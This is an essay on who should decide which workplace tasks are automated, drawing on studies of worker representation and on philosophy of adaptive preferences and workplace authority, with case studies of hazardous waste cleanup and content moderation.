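Unions speak for people who have already organised, but most of the 3,915 American workers surveyed for *Worker Voice in America* (Kochan, Yang and colleagues, 2019) had no union. They reported how much say they had on a range of workplace matters and how much they thought they ought to have, and the paper calls the difference a voice gap. Workers had less influence than they wanted over new technology, as well as over pay, benefits, promotions and job security. Nearly half of the non-union workers said they would vote for a union, compared with about a third in surveys from 1977 and 1995.

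Workers can easily answer that they ought to have more say, and their answers don't show what they would give up for it. In Armstrong and colleagues' experiment, promising workers a bonus won them over, but promising them input did not. Workers may want influence over technology largely because they expect technology to affect their pay and security. If so, the gaps they report on technology and on pay partly reflect the same complaint.

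In *Robots, Digitalization, and Worker Voice*, Belloc, Burdin and Landini used a survey of more than 20,000 workplaces in 28 European countries. They found that workplaces with employee representation were more likely to use robots, even after allowing for differences such as size and industry, although employers often worry that giving workers a say will slow automation. Representatives may make it easier to introduce a machine, because staff trust an arrangement negotiated by their own people. They may also push up wages, which gives the employer more to gain from replacing labour. Or well-run firms may be more likely to have both robots and representatives. A comparison of workplaces at one time can't separate these explanations.

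*Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?* (Genz, Bellmann and Matthes, 2019) found, in German survey data from 2016, that workplaces with a works council had less digital technology than similar ones without. But where a large share of the staff did physically demanding work, councils were associated with more digital technology. We would expect this pattern if councils resisted technology in general but welcomed it when it took over hard physical work. This is almost the only evidence of this kind on whether giving workers a say steers machines towards the worst tasks. However, the study measured how much technology each workplace had, not which tasks it took over. Staff with heavy work may also have set up councils in firms that were going to modernise anyway.

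A change in the law allows a better test, because it gives some firms worker representatives for reasons unrelated to their plans. German stock corporations once had to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards. A reform in August 1994 removed this duty for smaller companies founded after that date, while older ones kept it. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compares firms founded shortly before and after the reform and finds that those with worker directors had more capital and outsourced less. Worker directors evidently did not deter investment. However, "capital" includes buildings and vans as well as robots, and a minority on a board can be outvoted, unlike a council that can veto monitoring software.

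Finland offers a similar test of how representation affects workers. A 1991 law gave employees in firms with at least 150 staff a right to representation in management. In *Voice at Work*, Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2021) compared these firms with smaller ones before and after the change. They found no effect on quitting, and at most small improvements in health, job security and workers' ratings of their jobs. Productivity and capital per worker rose slightly. People's accounts of how the system worked in practice suggested that it helped the two sides share information but gave workers little extra power. The right may have added little because Finnish unions were already strong, and it might do more where workers start with less power.

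## Who should have the authority to decide?

Workers may deserve more or less say over automation than the law gives them, because employers, legislatures and engineers also have claims to decide which tasks people should stop doing.

### Workers: knowledge and consent

Riek and Irani argue that the people who do a job are best placed to judge what they value in it, what they want changed, and whether they want to be rid of it at all. To show how much conditions matter, they give the example of looking after small children or frail old people, which is dirty work but can also be safe and caring if the carer has proper equipment, enough time, decent pay and respect for her skill. An outsider who sees only the task is likely to blame it for problems caused by poor conditions.

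The argument for letting workers decide rests partly on their knowledge and partly on their consent, which support different powers. Knowledge alone would not require leaving the decision to workers, because an employer who listened carefully could learn what they know and then decide without them. But if workers should decide because their own bodies, hours and wages are at stake, even a manager who understood the job perfectly would still need their agreement.

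A Japanese nursing home bought a robot called Hug, which moves residents in and out of bed and could have saved carers from serious back injuries. Riek and Irani report that it was in a closet within days, because residents found it uncomfortable and carers felt that it took away the most important part of their job, "caring with one's own hands". The home could have learned this for less money by asking them before it bought the robot.

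A carer can't learn from a few days with a robot what lifting will have done to her back by the time she is sixty. Workers know far more than outsiders about what a day is like, but often no more about small risks or slow poisons such as lead, which nobody can feel building up in their blood.

Consent has a different weakness, since the terms can change after workers have agreed. Riek and Irani describe staff at the bank JPMorgan Chase and the fragrance company Symrise who worked closely with AI tools meant to assist them. After a year, the staff had unwittingly automated key parts of their own jobs, because the tools had learned from them. For consent to protect workers, the employer has to ask again when the machine starts doing something new.

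### Settling for too little

A worker can sincerely say that she doesn't mind a task and still deserve better. Jon Elster's *Sour grapes* (2016, first published in 1983) starts from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He thinks them sour because he expects never to get them, so his opinion can't justify keeping them from him, even if he loses nothing on a theory that counts only satisfied wants. Elster calls such preferences adaptive. Similarly, an employer can't defend a monotonous packing job by saying that the workers want nothing better if they stopped wanting better work because nobody ever offered it.

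Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* describes Jayamma, an Indian woman who worked at a brick kiln. The kiln paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion, and Jayamma did not protest. Nussbaum rejects two responses. One, which she calls subjective welfarism, counts all existing preferences equally, so Jayamma's acceptance of the wages becomes a reason to leave them alone. The other, which she calls platonism, works out what is good for people without giving any weight to what they want, and so ignores what they have learned from their own lives. Nussbaum would instead secure people's ability to do certain important things and leave them free not to do them. At the kiln, that would mean giving Jayamma access to equal pay and promotion, not forbidding her to carry bricks.

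Nussbaum also describes severely malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who had not thought of themselves that way. After a government programme taught them about health and hygiene, they demanded clean water, and she reports that they would not choose to return to their old way of life. People who have tried both arrangements are better judges than an outsider who has tried neither. An employer could apply this to packers by giving them three months of more varied work and then asking which job they want. The test isn't perfect, because people adapt to new arrangements too. A clerk who has let software write her letters for two years may have lost the desire or the ability to write them herself.

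Outsiders also see adaptive preferences where there are none. *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by the philosopher Serene Khader, describes several mistakes that Khader warns against. An outsider may assume that a person who chose the best of several bad options really wants it. Jayamma may have wanted equal wages all along and seen no point in asking. The outsider may also overlook a trade-off that poverty forces on her, or mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation. An engineer who pitied women for walking miles together to collect firewood might be making that last mistake.

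Khader recommends that institutions start with only a vague idea of what a good life requires and work out the rest with the people concerned. Such proposals respond to a worry about paternalism, which means overriding someone's choice for her own good. According to *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism*, a theory that counts only the desires people would have after some correction may encourage policies that override the desires they actually have. Deliberation reduces this danger but doesn't remove it, since Khader admits that some people may go on preferring what harms them. The reviewer also asks why, if a woman chooses sensibly among terrible options, we should say that anything is wrong with her preference and not just with the options.

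Adaptive preference is therefore a good reason to distrust the claim that workers don't mind a task, but a poor reason to take the task away. Anyone who thinks contented workers don't know what they are missing can offer them the alternative and see whether they prefer it. The same suspicion should apply to workers who want automation. A nurse may want software to write her notes because she has given up asking for enough colleagues to share the work.

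### Choosing under pressure

Many workers know exactly what they would prefer but can't get it. A cleaner may take night shifts because she needs the rent money, even though she knows they harm her sleep. Her agreement shows that working nights is better for her than having no job, but not that her employer has offered her fair terms.

In *When the Market Was “Left”* and a companion lecture, "Private Government", the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson writes, "Consent to an option within a set cannot justify the option set itself." She compares employment with coverture, the legal rule under which a woman lost her rights to own property and make contracts when she married. Suppose a reformer had let either spouse divorce at will and let couples change the terms by prenuptial agreement. A lucky few women would have escaped their husbands' control, but the default would still have left men with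 nearly all the power.

A worker's having only poor options doesn't by itself mean that someone else should choose among them for her. Taking away her best option leaves her with the second best, as the bans on dwarf tossing did to Manuel Wackenheim. The objection to her poor options applies to whoever can improve them, for example by raising the wage or offering a day shift, but hasn't.

### Colleagues, patients and people not yet hired

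Office workers disagree widely about the same tasks, which is no problem if each of them can decide whether to use the software. But a shared production line needs one decision for everybody, and a vote can be unfair.

Suppose a warehouse has 100 workers, ten of whom drive forklifts, and driverless forklifts would save $500,000 a year. If the company promised half of that to the other ninety workers, each would get about $2,800 a year. They might well vote for the change, and the drivers would lose their jobs with the apparent consent of "the workers". A fair procedure would give extra protection to the people who do the task, such as a guaranteed job at the same pay. Anderson has a related doubt about worker-owned and worker-managed firms, because negotiation seems difficult when people with different skills want different things.

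Some of the people with the most at stake are not workers. Nurses' unions often speak for patients. Riek and Irani report that Cathy Kennedy, president of the California Nurses Association, said that "no patient should be a guinea pig". The Reuters Institute's *Like nailing jell-o to a wall* reports grievances over AI from union representatives at news organisations, one of whom warned about fabrication as well as jobs and pay. Workers are often the first to notice a machine's mistakes, which is a good reason to hear them, but a union also has members to protect. If a robot made fewer medication errors than nurses do, patients would have reason to want it whatever the nurses thought, so a hospital should ask patients too.

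Future workers have no say in these decisions. An employer and a union can easily agree to protect every current employee and hire fewer people later, because neither side loses by it. Some of the people who are never hired will have missed out on a good job, and others will have escaped a bad one, as later generations of poor children did when sweeps stopped sending boys up chimneys. Only a public body is likely to represent either group.

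### Employers: ownership, cost and competition

An employer can argue that it owns the equipment, pays if the machine fails, and will lose business if its rivals automate first. Economists add that giving managers authority makes production more efficient. Anderson describes New England factories between the Civil War and the First World War where independent contractors each made one part of the product and sold it to the next contractor. The contractors wore out the machinery, hoarded information and delayed innovations until they could bargain over them. Firms run by managers replaced this system because managers could give orders that no contract had foreseen. Managers seem to need the same freedom to decide which tasks a machine should do.

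Anderson accepts that large firms need managers but objects that these managers do not answer to the people they manage. She calls most American workplaces "private governments", in which superiors can give orders and punish disobedience without having to give workers their reasons. American employers can dismiss people for almost any reason the law does not specifically forbid, including what workers do in their free time. She argues that efficiency may explain why somebody has to coordinate the work, but not why that person should have so much unaccountable power.

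She replies to the argument from ownership that property also restricts freedom. If one person owns a field, the law restricts everybody else's freedom to walk on it. This is usually justified because property gives people many more opportunities than they would have without it. Anyone who accepts that justification must also accept limits on owners when those limits add more to people's freedom than they take away. Owning a robot therefore doesn't settle whether the owner may replace a crew with it overnight.

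The argument that whoever bears the cost of automation should have a say in it applies to workers as well as employers. The company pays for the machine, but a worker who loses her job also loses her wages, and that loss doesn't appear in the company's accounts.

Competition is a harder problem, because a firm that keeps people on a task its rivals have automated may close, and then everybody loses their job. But this is a reason for a rule that binds all the rivals, not for letting each employer decide. Competition also helps to explain why American employers fight unions so hard. Anderson points out that unions there organise one firm at a time, so a firm that accepts one has to compete with firms that have none.

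Some economists deny that employers have any special power. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz compared telling an employee to type a letter with telling a grocer which brand of tuna to sell, since either side can end the arrangement. Anderson answers that by this reasoning Mussolini was not a dictator, because Italians could emigrate. Quitting often hurts the worker more than the firm. Cetty, in *Understanding the claims about labor markets in debates on ‘Private Government’*, adds that workers who stay in a job aren't necessarily satisfied with it, and that many of Anderson's critics assume full employment, which is rare.

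Critics also warn that limiting managers' authority would make firms less efficient. Cetty thinks some limits would do little harm, but mainly sets out what evidence each side would need. The German and Finnish studies of worker representation provide some of that evidence. They found no loss of investment, but the rights they tested were modest and did not include a veto over machines.

Anderson wants workers to have a voice in management, though she does not conclude that they should decide alone. She gives Germany's system of worker representation as one successful model, and cites a survey in which 85% of American workers wanted management and workers to run firms jointly.

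### Legislatures and the idea of good work

A binding minimum protects people who would otherwise have to trade their safety for a job, and it protects decent employers from rivals who save money by lowering standards. Anderson gives the example of the food company Nabisco, which threatened women on its production line with three-day suspensions for using the toilet. The regulator OSHA did not require employers to let workers use one until 1998. Nobody should have to bargain for access to a toilet. But minimum standards apply uniformly to very different workplaces, as Anderson notes, and officials enforce them least for the workers who need them most. They also limit what an employer may do without giving workers any part in running the firm.

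A legislature could go further and promote interesting work, for example by taxing software that takes over creative tasks. The philosopher Richard Arneson objected to such policies in 1987. *Meaningful Work and Market Socialism Revisited* (Arneson, 2009) restates his objection that a state that intervenes to provide meaningful work unfairly favours people who care about it over people who care about other things. Those other things include high pay and friendly company, which *Work, philosophy of* (Arneson, 1998) lists among the goods that work can provide.

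Suppose a program that drafts reports would let a firm pay each of its writers $5,000 more a year. One writer loves drafting, and another would rather have the money for her children. A law that reserves drafting for people helps the first writer at the second one's expense. The state would have to explain why the first writer's enjoyment of the work matters more than what the second wants to do with the money.

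Yeoman (2014), in *Conceptualising Meaningful Work as a Fundamental Human Need*, argues that free and dignified work is more than a matter of taste, because work is so central to modern life that people can't easily make up elsewhere for what a bad job denies them. This argument is persuasive for someone who spends ten hours a day on an assembly line, but less so for someone with a dull job who works short hours and sings in a choir.

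Arneson changed his mind. He now thinks fairness may require compensating people who come to need meaningful work through no fault or gamble of their own, perhaps most sensibly by providing such work. Keat (2009), in *Reply to Arneson*, agrees that the state may promote meaningful work, but defends the 1987 essay against one of Arneson's own criticisms.

Arneson's original objection was about an efficient economy in which workers already managed their firms and shared the benefits and burdens fairly. Where employers decide and some people have no good options, the state isn't interfering with a fair outcome. The objection is also weaker against safety standards than against rules about interest or variety, because a crushed hand gets in the way of almost any plan, whether a person values money, music or her job, while boredom at work does that only to some people. Legislatures therefore have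 a good case for setting a minimum for safety and guaranteeing workers a say over tedium, but a much weaker case for deciding which tasks are interesting enough to keep.

### What engineers can and cannot settle

An engineer can say whether a robot will work, how often it will fail, what it will cost to maintain and which hazards will remain. Workers and legislators need those answers and usually can't work them out themselves. But knowing how to build a lifting robot doesn't help an engineer judge whether lifting is degrading or who should get the money the robot saves.

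Technical training can even distort how engineers see the question. Riek and Irani describe research on engineers who break a job into subtasks and assign each to a person or a machine. In care work, they assign the physical labour to the robot and leave the emotional labour to the carer. But a carer may comfort someone while washing her, in which case the emotional labour is not a separate task. The same research found that German roboticists often treated workers as people to persuade rather than as experts who might have good reasons to refuse a robot.

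Workers also know things about the machines that engineers don't. The journalist Simon Head compared a machine shop in Chemnitz, Germany, where machinists decided how to make each part, with Caterpillar and John Deere in the United States, where engineers dictated the process. Design flaws that emerged during machining were hard to fix at the American firms because of the distance between machinists and managers. The comparison shows that the engineers' knowledge was incomplete, though a handful of factories can't prove that one system is better.

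Engineers are entitled to refuse to build something they think will harm people. That gives them authority over their own work and a duty to warn others, but not the right to decide for a nurse which parts of nursing are beneath her.

### Dividing the decision

Since each candidate judges only some questions well, an obvious solution is to divide the authority between them.

| Question | Who decides | What they should not decide |
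|---|---|---|
| How large is the risk? | Independent experts | Whether it is too large |
| How much risk may anyone run at work? | Legislature or regulator | Which work is interesting |
| Is the task tedious or degrading to do? | The people who do it | How safe it is |
| What should change? | Employer and workers, by bargaining | Anything below the legal minimum |

Under this scheme, no single group would make every judgment involved in calling a task unfit for people. An employer could not declare a task degrading on its workers' behalf, and workers could not waive the legal limit on solvent in the air. Experts would have to publish the choices behind their risk estimates, since what they count affects how large a risk looks.

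People will disagree about which kind of question a dispute raises. A company will call the pace of warehouse work a business matter, while the pickers will call it a health matter. Someone neutral, such as the chair of a German conciliation committee, has to decide which it is. Questions of stigma are not only for the people who do the task to decide, since other people with dwarfism also had a stake in Wackenheim's shows.

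The biggest difficulty arises when bargaining fails. If the employer may then automate the task anyway, workers have only a right to be heard. If the task must stay as it is, they can veto even a machine that patients need. Binding arbitration avoids both results but gives the decision to an outsider. Without arbitration, the outcome depends on who can hold out longer, so a cleaner without a union has much less power than Hyundai's workers, whose union could stop the assembly lines.

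### Clearing hazardous waste

The scheme is well suited to hazardous waste cleanup, which even Riek and Irani agree robots should do. Suppose 20 people remove leaking drums from an old chemical works, and toxicologists estimate that each faces a 1 in 500 risk of death per year. Britain's limit for workers is 1 in 1,000, so the regulator stops the job, even if all 20 would accept the risk for the pay.

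The employer could then buy better suits and extraction equipment, which would cut the risk to 1 in 5,000, or a robot that nearly eliminates the risk and needs only six operators. With the suits, the crew would suffer one death every 250 years on average. At the regulator's 2001 figure of about £1 million for preventing a death, removing that risk is worth £4,000 a year, so the law probably wouldn't require an expensive robot. The crew can say how miserable a shift in a sealed suit is, which toxicologists haven't measured. They and the employer can then bargain over the choice, and might agree on the suits with shorter shifts, or on the robot with retraining and pay protection for the 14 people it replaces.

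The scheme works here because each question can be answered separately. Experts can measure the danger, the law already sets a limit, and the client wants clean ground and doesn't care whether people or machines clean it. The employer also can't move the polluted site to a country with weaker rules.

### Moderating violent and abusive posts

Almost every part of the scheme fails for content moderation. Experts need data to estimate the risk, but moderators work under non-disclosure agreements, according to Context's *'Bosses see us as machines'*. In TimesLIVE's *Big tech content moderators unite to tackle mental trauma* (2025), the contractor Telus says distressing material makes up less than 5% of what its moderators review. Even if that is right, someone who reviews 400 videos a day could see almost 20 distressing ones, and no regulator has a figure for how many a person can safely watch.

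It is also unclear whose law should set the minimum. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa in an Era of Digital Apartheid* (2025), a study by researchers working with a moderators' union, found moderation in 43 of Africa's 55 countries, with 17 major firms serving mostly North American and European clients. A company can respond to a strict rule in one country by moving the work to another. TimesLIVE reports that 2,000 moderators in Barcelona were sent home in April 2025 after Meta ended a contract with Telus. Meta said it had moved the work elsewhere. Spanish law may not have been the reason, but the move shows how easily Meta can relocate moderation.

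Moderators would judge tedium and stigma under the scheme, but their main complaint is psychological harm, which is a matter for both them and medical experts. They also disagree about what the work means. News & Letters' *Data Workers Fight Back* reports that some consider the work necessary to protect their communities, while others stress the trauma. One Nigerian man chose the job because he "didn't want people to go through life seeing these graphic things", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Is Replacing Online Moderators, But It's Bad at the Job* (2025).

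Bargaining fails because moderators often work for a contractor, while the platform controls the money and decides what to automate. Berfin Sirin Tunc, who moderates TikTok for Telus in Turkey, told TIME that she earned a little over $4 an hour and that asking her employer for a decent salary would change nothing. She told TimesLIVE that Telus had fired friends of hers who were in the union. Telus says that workers' wellbeing is a top priority.

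Moderators have nevertheless said what they want. A global alliance of their unions has proposed eight protocols, including strict time limits on viewing harmful material and blurring or greyscaling it, according to UNI Global Union's *Tech Workers Rising*. Many moderators told TIME that a living wage would be among the most welcome changes. These are changes to working conditions, as Riek and Irani would expect. AI has not always improved those conditions so far. A moderator in Tunisia said in UNI Global Union's *Global content moderators alliance demands Mental Health Protocols in Tech supply chain* that daily video targets had more than doubled in a year. Like TikTok's moderators in Berlin, many of the people who helped to train the AI look set to lose their jobs to it, according to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026).

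Even with good wages and strong unions, moderators and platforms could not fairly settle the question between themselves, because users see what the software misses and lose what it wrongly removes. In August 2025 Bloomberg Law described AI as bad at moderation. Models have improved a great deal since, but the public should also have a say in how many mistakes to accept in exchange for sparing moderators the work.

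Legislators could repair part of the scheme by making platforms responsible for everyone who moderates their content, wherever the moderators work and whoever employs them. A country with a large market could require exposure limits, independent health studies and bargaining with the platform itself as conditions of doing business there. Platforms could then no longer avoid the rules by moving the work abroad. Moderators abroad would still depend on a legislature they cannot vote for.
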